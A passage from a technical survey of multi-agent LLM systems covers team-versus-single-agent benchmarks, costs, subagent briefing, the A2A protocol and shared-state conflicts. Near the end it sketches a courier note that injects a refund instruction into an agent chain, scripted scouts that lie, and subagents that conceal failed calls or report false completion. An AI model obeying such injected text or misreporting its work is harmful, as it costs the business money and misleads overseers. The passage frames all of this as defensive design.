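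The threshold is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the turning point could lie well to either side. There are also only six benchmarks, and configurations on the same benchmark resemble one another. Correcting for this raises the p-value of the second term from 0.004 to 0.105, so the term is no longer significant. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call saturation their most robust finding, because the baseline's own effect remains significant after the correction. But that effect is positive, and it shows only that tasks that suit one agent tend to suit teams as well. Chance may also contribute to the apparent saturation, because a team will tend to look better by comparison where a single agent happens to score low.

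A separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which were added to Kim and colleagues' earlier study of 180 configurations, offers better support for the threshold. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination used only 20 tasks, though, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), presents the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

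The claim that teams suffer on tool-heavy tasks is weaker. It rests on a negative interaction between the number of tools and "efficiency", which is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. The interaction's p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.205 after the same correction. The negative sign also doesn't clearly show a penalty on teams. Taken alone, it means that high efficiency helps less as the number of tools grows, and single agents have the highest efficiency. In the raw scores, some teams did slightly better than single agents and others slightly worse on the 16-tool benchmark, while the worst losses came with four tools. Coordination may well be harder with many tools, but six benchmarks can't establish this when they differ in so many other ways.

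Kim and colleagues report that the regression picks the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. It chose wrongly for three newer models tested on web research, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0. It picked the hybrid team for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team scored highest each time. As expected, the model that scored highest alone gained the least from working in a team. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% with its best team, while the Gemini models rose from 36% to 50% and from 34% to 48%.

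### What "17.2 times" measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. They define amplification in two ways, and the simpler one is a ratio of failure rates:

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

P is the share of tasks completed. Single agents completed 46.6% on average and independent teams 37.0%, so the ratio is 63.0/53.4, or about 1.2. For centralized teams, which completed 46.3%, it is about 1.0. (Kim and colleagues give a range of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.)

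The larger numbers come from a measure that uses token counts in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with a single agent set at 1. Hybrid teams score 5.1, decentralized teams 7.8 and independent teams about 17. Because the measure estimates extra work, a score of 17 does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. It is also strange that independent teams score highest, since their agents exchange no messages and the study's own error classification records no coordination failures for them.

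The direction of the result is still plausible, because an orchestrator can compare what its subagents return and reject a figure that conflicts with another. The rate of errors in which an agent ignored something already established was 8.3% in centralized teams and 24.1% in independent ones. But the experiment barred the aggregator in an independent team from comparing or voting on answers, so the 17.2 figure doesn't apply to a system that adds even a simple vote.

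### Teams that can spend more

A fixed token budget puts a team at a disadvantage, which a company deploying one can avoid by paying for more tokens when it needs a better answer. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns on average, and single agents took 7.2. If both use 4,800 tokens, the team has about 170 per turn and the single agent about 670. The fitted curve predicts 69 turns with six agents and 157 with ten, so a larger team would have almost no tokens left for reasoning in each turn.

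It is hard to tell, however, how closely Kim and colleagues matched the budgets. Their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three subagents of a centralized team a combined total of up to 45. They also report 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for single agents and 21.5 for centralized teams, even though the two had almost the same success rate. Both figures can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, the objection that matching left the teams with too small a budget is much weaker.

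Other studies have varied the budget directly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat teams on questions with several linked steps when both have the same number of reasoning tokens. The theoretical case uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

A message that an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the correct answer than the context does. An agent that has the whole context and uses it perfectly therefore gains nothing from exchanging summaries with other agents. Real models use long contexts imperfectly. By the same argument, teams should catch up with a single agent as it gets worse at using its context, or as the teams use more compute.

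Extra compute does not always help. In *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026), a team failed to beat a single agent when both made the same number of model calls. With two to three times the compute, the team only tied the single agent, both scoring 0.739. *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs and proves them correct, had a better result with a team that splits a proof into smaller goals. Extra calls to one copy of the team were worthwhile up to about 1,200 calls, after which starting a second copy was a better use of the budget. For agents working in sequence, that point came at about 22 calls. A team can therefore use a larger budget than one agent can, provided that the task breaks into pieces and something reliable, here a proof checker, can judge each piece.

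*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate and a related method, in which several models' answers feed into a further round, used compute more efficiently than single-agent methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions answered without tools. The result may not carry over to tool use, where one agent can leave a file or a booking in a bad state for the others.

Evidence from a wider set of studies favours single agents. *PACE* (2026) pools 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent could sample several answers or had a budget matched to the team's. The team was no more accurate than the single agent in 74% of the comparisons, and its accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower on average. Without one study that pulls the average down, the gap is still about 3 points.

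### Fifty web apps and a larger bill

Agent teams remain expensive even with newer models. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, reports a comparison from October. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 complete web applications from written specifications, alone and as teams, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In a team, the lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Browser agents then tested each finished app by clicking through it, and the score is the average share of tests passed.

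| Model and effort | One agent | Team | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12.4 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 11.9 min | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38.4 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 27.6 min | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) |
| Opus, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20.3 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 26.6 min | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 74.7 min | 93.2%, $122, 174.1 min | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) |

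Costs are averages per app and times are medians. A team cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as one agent. Only the first of the four score differences is statistically significant. Each setup ran once, so the other differences could easily be noise, although the interval for Opus at maximum effort is also consistent with a real gain.

Most of the extra money went on cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and bills at a lower rate when the application sends it again. Each subagent adds another context, containing the specification and its work so far, which the application resends at each call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app, compared with 55 million for the single agent, and the discount did not offset the increase.

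Working in parallel did not always save time, because the two leads organized the work differently. Sol's lead split the app among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* likewise describes thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel agents, with speed secondary. It says that teams usually use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent, because agents duplicate context, message each other and summarize their work at each handoff.

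Zhang (2026) found similarly small gains in a second coding study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, in which agents built whole programs from specifications. On randomly drawn tasks, parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks.

Much of the team's advantage came from checking. In some tasks, the agent could run a reference version of the program it had to reproduce. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence that told a single agent to start by probing that version recovered most of the team's gain on hard tasks, at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checked its own work more, and the team's advantage shrank. A fresh context also helped. In long runs, a single agent that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one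 that kept its old conversation. Teams also wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions, which might matter to whoever maintains it.

Delegation can also cut costs if the subagents are cheap. *Delegent* (Lin, 2026) kept a frontier model in charge of each task and had it pass narrow jobs, such as running tests or searching documents, to a small model on the user's own hardware. When the small model had 27 billion parameters, spending on the frontier model fell by 67% for coding and 59% for search, with no loss in performance. These figures exclude the cost of the hardware.

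Kim and colleagues had much less success with weak subagents. On web research, GPT-5 directing GPT-5 nano scored 19%, 15 points below an all-GPT-5 team. The choice of what to delegate may explain the difference from Lin's results. Lin attributes most of the saving to a short instruction that left the main coding work with the frontier model.

### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

Searching a large codebase is one of the easiest tasks to divide among agents, because one agent can miss a flaw without spoiling another's work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents had separate virtual machines but the same prompt, and they shared a forum for coordinating and reviewing one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported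 flaw was new and valid. Anthropic compared this setup with its standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents were told to search only the core directories of each project, and roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside them. The coordinated agents found flaws at a fairly steady rate, so after 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 32 in the core code, compared with the independent agents' 21. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on core code.

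Most of the difference in the totals therefore came from a larger budget and the freedom to search anywhere. That freedom had some value, because the agents used it to search where flaws were easiest to find, build tools for themselves and specialize in particular kinds of flaw. But Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom, so the experiment can't separate the value of coordination from the value of a wider search. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so it makes sense to run both methods if finding every flaw matters more than the price.

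Work is harder when the agents depend on each other. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that paired agents lose nearly half their capability on shared programming tasks.

### One agent playing every role

If all the agents in a team run on the same model and take turns, one agent could play every role. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, using a single agent that keeps one conversation. At each step, the software adds the instructions for the next role, such as reviewer, and the model replies based on the whole conversation so far, including any tool results.

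They also prove that, under certain conditions, this produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would. Tools must behave predictably, the next role must depend only on the visible history, and the model must pick its words by a fixed rule or with shared randomness. Both versions then give the same model the same input at every step. But the proof assumes that the separate agents would have seen the same history. It does not cover subagents that start with a clean context or work at the same time, and these two abilities are the main reasons to use subagents.

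The saving comes from the key-value cache, where a model stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already read. If L_t is the length of the text before the model at step *t*, and ΔL_t is the part added since the last step, the costs of reading compare as follows:

Separate agents: Σ L_t

One agent: Σ ΔL_t

Suppose three roles take turns, and the shared history is 10,000 tokens long at the first turn, 12,000 at the second and 14,000 at the third. Separate agents that share no cache process 36,000 tokens in total. A single agent that reuses its cache processes the first 10,000 and then only the 2,000 added before each later turn, for a total of 14,000. Neither total includes the computation needed to generate the replies.

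Jiawei Xu and colleagues compared a single agent with separate agents on automatically designed workflows, using GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. When their own method designed the workflows, the single agent matched or slightly beat the separate agents on all six public benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering. With workflows from an earlier method, AFlow, using a single agent cut the cost on HotpotQA from $1.44 to $0.53 but lowered the score from 72.1 to 68.4. The single agent also matched the original teams on TravelPlanner, which requires planning a trip with tools, at a lower cost.

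The dollar figures are estimates of the savings from an ideal cache. When the researchers measured an open model, Qwen-3 8B, with a real cache, the single agent was about as fast as the separate agents, and slightly slower in one case. The evidence that one agent can match the accuracy of separate agents is therefore stronger than the evidence on cost.

Anthropic now gives its customers similar advice. *Building agents*, which it published in October 2026, recommends merging many subagents back into the main agent. Anthropic says large companies tend to give each department its own subagent, and details get lost between them. It suggests replacing them with one agent that loads sets of instructions, called skills, when a task needs them, and loads tools the same way through a search function. Anthropic says that this design often produced better quality across several companies, and that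 one customer's agent ran about twice as fast. It gives no scores, so outsiders can't judge how large or typical the improvement was.

The same guidance recommends subagents only when one agent's performance measurably drops as its context fills, when several tasks need fresh contexts in parallel, or when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. None of these cases requires a permanent team, since an agent can start a subagent for one large search and do everything else itself.

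### A decision procedure

These results suggest taking the following questions in order, and stopping as soon as a cheaper remedy works.

1. **Can the parts proceed separately?** List what each part needs from the others. Research on Asian and European markets can run in parallel, while planning, writing and testing one feature all draw on the same knowledge. If most steps need the result of the step before, use one agent. A separate tester is the main exception, because it needs only the finished work and the criteria for passing.
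2. **Does a part read much and return little?** Anthropic suggests a subagent where a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens and the main task needs few of them. If the trouble is one long session that has stopped making progress, try restarting it with an empty conversation first.
3. **Are there too many tools?** Anthropic treats 15 to 20 as a warning sign and recommends tool search before a team, because it can cut token use by up to 85% and improve the choice of tool. Divide the tools among agents if wrong choices persist, or if some tools need tighter permissions.
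4. **How well does one agent do?** Test it on a sample of real tasks, with an instruction to check its own work. A high score leaves little for a team to add. The 45% threshold is only a prompt for caution, since Sol at medium effort scored 77.6% alone and still gained from a team. (That score counts tests passed within each app, so it is not strictly comparable with a share of tasks completed.)
5. **What does each extra point cost?** Run the team on the same sample, and compare it with spending the money on higher reasoning effort or a better model. The sample has to be large enough: with 50 apps, Vals AI could detect a gain of 7 points but not one of 3.

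In the refund example, the order, the policy and the payment record are all needed for one decision, so the task fails the first test. One agent could make that decision. If the shop wants added protection, it could let only a separate agent or a person send the money.

### The price of one more point

The last question comes down to a short calculation:

cost per point = (cost of team − cost of single agent) / (score of team − score of single agent)

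For Sol at medium effort, the team costs $3.07 − $1.22 = $1.85 more per app and scores 84.9 − 77.6 = 7.3 points higher, so each additional point costs about $0.25 per app. The table gives the same calculation for the other teams in the Vals AI results and for two ways of improving a single agent.

| Change | Extra cost per app | Extra points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium: one agent to team | $1.85 | 7.3 | $0.25 |
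| Sol, maximum: one agent to team | $3.72 | 1.4 | $2.66 |
| Opus, medium: one agent to team | $5.02 | −0.3 | No gain |
| Opus, maximum: one agent to team | $98.23 | 3.4 | $28.89 |
| Sol, one agent: medium to maximum effort | $3.60 | 11.4 | $0.32 |
| One agent, medium: Sol to Opus | $2.86 | 13.9 | $0.21 |

The first figure is uncertain because the team's true gain could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12.4 points, which puts the cost per point between $0.15 and $0.80. For the other three teams, the interval includes zero gain, so the cost per point has no upper limit.

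The single Opus agent at medium effort, in the last row, costs $1.01 more per app than Sol's team and scores 6.6 points higher. It also scores higher and costs less than both of Sol's maximum-effort setups. Sol's team is still the better choice for a developer who can spend $3 but not $4 per app, or who needs the app in 12 minutes instead of 20. The Opus team at maximum effort has the top score in the comparison. It scores 1.7 points higher than the single Opus agent and costs about $118 more per app, or $69 per additional point.

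## Passing instructions, messages and results between agents

According to *MS-Eval* (2026), each subagent in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor works in an isolated context, so it lacks anything the main agent leaves out of the instruction. The instruction must state the goal, the limits on what the subagent may do, what others have already tried, the form of the answer, and the evidence to include with it.

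### A poor and a good instruction

Suppose an orchestrator wants a subagent to investigate the app that logs users out after a minute. A poor instruction fits on one line:

```text
Look into the logout bug.
```

The subagent can't tell whether to explain the bug or fix it, and it may spend most of its time on causes that the orchestrator has already ruled out. A better instruction for the same task might read:

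```text
Goal: Find out why the app logs users out about a minute after login.
Known: It happens in every browser. The server did not restart.
Unconfirmed: The session expiry time may be wrong.
Tried: Clearing cookies made no difference.
Limits: Read and search files only. Do not edit anything. Stop after
  finding one cause that a test could disprove, or after 15 minutes.
Return: The cause in one sentence, with the file, the line number and
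  the text of that line. List anything you could not open.
```

The extra lines add about a hundred tokens, far fewer than a single duplicated search uses. Anthropic reached a similar format while building its research system in 2025. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. According to ZenML's *Building a multi agent research system for complex information tasks*, Anthropic's early instructions were sometimes as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and agents given too little detail duplicated work or left gaps. The stopping rule follows teaching slides from UT Austin, whose sample instruction ends the search after "one falsifiable cause or 12 minutes".

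The "Unconfirmed" line is easy to overlook, but there is experimental evidence for keeping guesses apart from facts. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, compared a single agent that searched the web itself with an orchestrator that had to send each question to a search subagent. They used four models from 2025, and each request asked for several independent facts, such as the release years of five books. When the facts were older than the models' training data, both setups averaged 77% accuracy. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the orchestrator's team 66%. The worst drop was for GPT-5 on economic growth rates for 2025, from 89% alone to 35% with delegation. (Qwen, the weakest model working alone, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions.)

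Many of the errors began in the orchestrator's instructions to its subagents. The user's requests listed titles without saying that they were books, so the orchestrator often filled in that detail itself. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the release year of Lord Huron's song with the same title. The subagent gave the song's correct year, 2015, but the user was asking about the novel. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked about a film. The novel appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on.

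When GPT-5 had to delegate and its instruction named the type of work, such as a book or song, the type was correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for new ones. GPT-5 also added wrong details to its searches when it worked alone, but less often, and it could then see both the user's request and the results that contradicted its guess. Presenting the guess as part of the question caused the problem, though it was reasonable enough to guess that an unfamiliar title was a song. Including the user's exact words in the instruction would at least give the subagent a chance to notice the mismatch.

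Orchestrators also leave out facts they do have. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, includes a system whose orchestrator briefs a coding subagent through two free-text fields, one for the task and one for its context. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had the name of a required data field but left it out of every call to a subagent. Most of these cases involved compliance reviews, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of that gap may exist because the tasks with more details to pass on were harder.

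### A full trace, a summary or a stored file

An orchestrator could avoid omissions by giving each subagent its entire history. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, tested this on 50 tasks from GAIA, the web research benchmark. Their orchestrator starts each subagent with four things, which they write as a tuple:

Φ = (*I*, *C*, *T*, *M*)

*I* is the instruction, *C* the context from earlier work, *T* the set of tools and *M* the model. The researchers varied only *C*. Subagents completed 86% of the tasks with no context beyond the instruction, 84% with the orchestrator's full context, and 96% with a selection the orchestrator made for them. The paper's scores for each level of difficulty add up to slightly different totals of 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, the advantage of selecting context is only four to six tasks out of 50, so the result is suggestive at best. It does fit Ruan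 and colleagues' explanation that subagents with no context lacked clues from earlier steps, while those with full context had too much irrelevant text.

The same choice arises when the subagent reports back. Suppose it has read forty files and produced a 60,000-token trace, and the orchestrator will call its model 20 more times before it finishes. Each call resends the whole context, so the model processes the returned text 20 times.

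| What the subagent returns | Tokens read over 20 calls | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, 60,000 tokens | 1,200,000 | The useful line is buried in irrelevant text |
| Summary, 200 tokens | 4,000 | The summary omits something the orchestrator needs |
| Reference to a stored file, 50 tokens | 1,000, plus anything it opens | The orchestrator never opens the file, or can't |

If the orchestrator opens a 2,000-token extract from the stored file with ten calls left, the extract adds 20,000 tokens over those calls. The discount on cached input lowers the price of rereading but doesn't free space in the context. A short summary with a reference to the full record therefore seems the best default. Subagents in AOrchestra typically return something close to this, with a summary, any relevant files and, if they fail, the error messages. An agent can also store text for its own later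 use. Willison notes that the lead agent in Anthropic's research system saved its plan to a separate memory because the software cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens.

Summaries tend to leave out failures. In the experiments of Stojanovska and colleagues, the orchestrator received only each subagent's final answer. When a website blocked access to a page, single agents answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for teams that had to delegate and 52% for teams that could choose whether to delegate. The affected questions differed between setups, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. But unreported failures are also a plausible cause. In one trace, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked it. The subagent didn't mention this, so the orchestrator sent more requests that hit the same obstacle.

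Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains. Having the software report them may be more reliable, since the program that runs a subagent's tool calls already records which ones failed and could attach that list to the subagent's answer.

An answer without evidence is also hard to trust. One subagent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but its orchestrator misremembered the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators openly rejected a correct answer in no more than 0.3% of cases, but they asked the same question again after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones. A link to a source, such as the publisher's page, might have prevented some of these repeats.

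### Agent2Agent, step by step

An orchestrator and its subagents normally run in one company's software, so their developer can choose any message format. Agents that belong to different companies need a shared format, and the most prominent standard is Agent2Agent (A2A). Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the standard treats the agent doing the work as opaque. The client, meaning the agent or application that requests the work, has no access to that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

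For instance, suppose the shop with the broken kettle wants to know whether its courier damaged the parcel. The shop's case agent contacts a claims agent that the courier runs, and the exchange goes as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The shop's agent fetches the courier's Agent Card, a file that gives the claims agent's name, skills, addresses and security requirements. The card normally sits at a fixed path on the courier's site, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The shop could also find it in a registry or have a developer enter its location.
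2. **Choice of connection.** The card lists the available connection types in order of preference, and the shop's software takes the first one that it supports. It states the A2A version with every request, because the courier's server will otherwise assume the older version 0.3.
3. **Request.** The shop's agent sends a message made up of parts. Each part holds text, the contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The claims agent can answer a simple question with a message of its own. For longer work it creates a task and returns an identifier.
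4. **Progress.** By default, the request stays open until the task ends or needs something from the client, which could cause a timeout if the investigation takes 20 minutes. The shop's software can instead ask for an immediate reply and then check the task at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or register an address where the courier will send them.
5. **Questions.** If the claims agent needs a photograph of the kettle, it pauses the task and asks for one. The shop's agent replies with the photograph and the same task identifier.
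6. **Result.** The claims agent attaches its output to the task as one or more artifacts, which consist of the same kinds of parts as a message.

The finished task might look like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{"id": "claim-118",
 "contextId": "order-5521",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
 "artifacts": [{
   "artifactId": "finding-1",
   "parts": [
     {"text": "A depot worker reported a crushed box on 3 March."},
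     {"data": {"scan_id": "L-2207", "damaged": true}}]}]}
```

The `contextId` groups related tasks and messages, so a later question about the same order can refer to it. The client can tell from a task's state what it can do next. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data format, defines nine task states, including one for tasks whose state is unknown.

| State | Meaning | What the client can do |
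|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | Wait or cancel |
| Working | The agent is processing it | Wait or cancel |
| Input required | The agent needs more information | Send it |
| Authentication required | The agent needs proof of authorization | Supply it |
| Completed | The work is finished | Collect the artifacts |
| Failed | The work ended with an error | Start a new task |
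| Canceled | The task stopped before completion | Start a new task |
| Rejected | The agent declined the task | Revise the request or ask another agent |

The last four states are final, and sending another message to a task in one of them produces an error. The separate states for failure and refusal give the client information that the bare answers in the search experiment lacked. But a claims agent that couldn't open the depot's records could still mark the task as completed and write a confident paragraph.

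A2A does a different job from MCP, and one system can use both. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. Its agent reads the restaurant's stock records through MCP and requests prices from suppliers' agents through A2A. A supplier's agent may reply with a question or suggest a substitute, which a stock database would not do. The boundary isn't strict, because a developer can also offer an agent's simpler skills as MCP tools.

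Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, that June. IBM's competing protocol merged into it in August. The first stable version, 1.0, followed in March 2026. On August 17, 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250.

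More than 150 organizations supported A2A by April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps, and that WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way. The number of supporting organizations doesn't show how many tasks agents exchange through A2A.

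### What KQML and FIPA-ACL specified

Researchers designed languages for software agents long before language models could read ordinary text. The best known are KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, which an industry consortium called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published later that decade. Both draw on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats utterances as actions such as asserting, asking or promising. A simplified FIPA-ACL message from the front-desk agent in the refund example might look like this:

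```text
(request
  :sender front-desk
  :receiver payments
  :content (cancel-refund draft-31)
  :ontology shop-refunds
  :reply-with q7)
```

The first word, called a performative, labels the message as a request. If the front-desk agent were only reporting that someone had cancelled the refund, it would use `inform` instead. The `ontology` field names a shared vocabulary that defines "refund" and "draft", and `reply-with` gives a code that the answer must include.

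Free text, such as the earlier message about an old configuration file, leaves all of this unspecified. A2A restores some of the structure by adding identifiers and task states, but the text inside a message can still be either a report or an order. The older languages were precise, but developers had to agree on a vocabulary before two agents could exchange anything useful. Language models remove most of that work. A team can still borrow the easiest part of the older approach by adding a field that marks each message as a report, a question or a request.

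Such a label records what kind of message the sender intended, but it can't show that the content is true or that the sender has the right to make the request.

### One lying scout, and facts divided among four agents

Anthropic used its Claude models to test how well agents judge one another's reports in two experiments published in August 2026. In the first, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, which gave scripted reports on overlapping parts of the world. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

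Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One trusted every scout and averaged their reports, and the other ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to matching a listener that knew who was lying. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

In the second experiment, which had no liar, four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these showed that the other option was better. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. Each model had 400 episodes, so chance can't explain a gap that large. A single agent with all the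 facts chose correctly nearly every time, so the groups' errors came from failing to share and use information rather than from poor judgment.

Anthropic points to a pattern familiar from studies of human groups, in which people either never mention what only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. Making agents more suspicious would help in the first experiment, because the listener would give less weight to the liar. In the second it would do harm, because the one agent with a decisive fact also looks like an outlier. Bayes' rule shows what separates the two cases:

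odds after = odds before × P(others' reports | claim true) / P(others' reports | claim false)

In the scout example, one scout says that a route is fast, and two others who can see the same route say that it is slow. If the listener starts with even odds and each scout is independently right 90% of the time, the first report raises the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of "fast". Each of the other two reports divides the odds by 9, which leaves odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance that the route is fast.

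Suppose one agent reports that a job candidate failed a background check, and the other three have never had access to the file. They would say nothing about the check whether or not the candidate had failed it, so the fraction in the formula is 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, which means the report is 90% likely to be true. An agent that mistakes the others' silence for disagreement will wrongly reject the report. If it instead distrusts every unsupported report, for example by treating each as 60% reliable, the failed check may no longer outweigh the facts that all the agents know.

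The recipient therefore needs to know who could have observed the fact, and a general trust setting can't provide that information. Anthropic makes a related point about human institutions, in which courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents usually have no reputation and no memory of one another when they meet.

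### Keeping the source attached

An agent that receives a bare statement has no way to find out who made the observation. The risk is greater when the statement is an instruction. Suppose the case agent reads a courier's note containing "refund this customer in full". The note may reflect a clerk's mistake, or someone may have written it to get money from the shop. If the case agent writes "refund in full" in its summary, the payments agent receives those words from a colleague whose instructions it normally follows, with no sign that they came from outside.

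*MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models have no built-in way to separate different people's instructions in a shared context. A2A doesn't solve this problem. Its `role` field records only whether a message came from the client or from the agent doing the work, so a sentence that the claims agent copied from a stranger's email has the same role as the agent's own conclusion. Companies can sign their Agent Cards so that clients can check that nobody has altered them, but a signature doesn't show whether what the agent later reports is true. Developers can record sources in the metadata of messages and artifacts, but the standard doesn't require it.

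A team can require every finding to come with its origin. In the logout example, the subagent might return:

```json
{"kind": "report",
 "claim": "Sessions expire after 60 seconds.",
 "source": "auth.ts, line 41",
 "obtained_by": "read_file, call 17",
 "status": "observed",
 "failed_calls": ["read server settings: access denied"]}
```

The orchestrator can open line 41 to check the claim and can see that the server settings remain unexamined. Where possible, the software should fill in `obtained_by` and `failed_calls` from its own records, because a model can misstate or invent a source. Every later summary should keep the source of any text quoted from outside. In the refund example, the payments agent would then receive "a courier's note says to refund in full" and could check it against the shop's policy, which gives couriers no authority over refunds.

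A source label doesn't force a model to take the source into account, so the shop still needs the limit inside `issue_refund` that blocks any payment above the original price. Labels also help the orchestrator count independent sources, so that it doesn't mistake repeated results for strong confirmation. If three subagents report the same growth rate but all took it from one web page, the orchestrator has only one source, and a mistake on that page would mislead all three.

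## Keeping agents from overwriting each other's work

One agent can undo another's work without either noticing, because the damage happens in their shared state, meaning anything several agents can read and change through tools. Database engineers have dealt with the same problem since the 1970s, and most remedies for agents are adapted from theirs. Yang, Li and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are failures to control simultaneous access.

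### Two agents overspend a budget

Suppose two agents are planning an event on a budget of $100. One needs $60 for a room and the other needs $70 for food. Each has a tool that reads the amount left and a tool that writes a new amount.

| Step | Room agent | Food agent | Budget record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the budget | | $100 left |
| 2 | | Reads the budget | $100 left |
| 3 | Reserves $60, writes "$40 left" | | $40 left |
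| 4 | | Reserves $70, writes "$30 left" | $30 left |

Both calls succeed without errors, and the record shows $30 left even though the agents have committed $130. The food agent's write has erased the room agent's, a problem database engineers call a lost update. Each agent acted correctly on what it had read.

A version check prevents this. The budget now carries a version number, say 7, which goes up by one with every change. Each write has to include the version that the agent read, and the tool accepts the write only if that version is still current. The room agent writes first, so the budget moves to version 8. The food agent then makes this call:

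```json
{"name": "reserve", "arguments": {"amount": 70, "expected_version": 7}}
```

The tool refuses it:

```json
{"text": "Budget is now at version 8, with $40 left. Nothing reserved.", "isError": true}
```

The food agent can now choose a cheaper menu or ask for more money. Each agent has to reserve the money before placing an order, because a refusal after the order would come too late.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) applies the same idea to a code repository. Its system, STORM, gives every file a version number and records which version each agent has read. If an agent tries to write from an outdated view, the system rejects the write and returns the current state, so the agent can try again.

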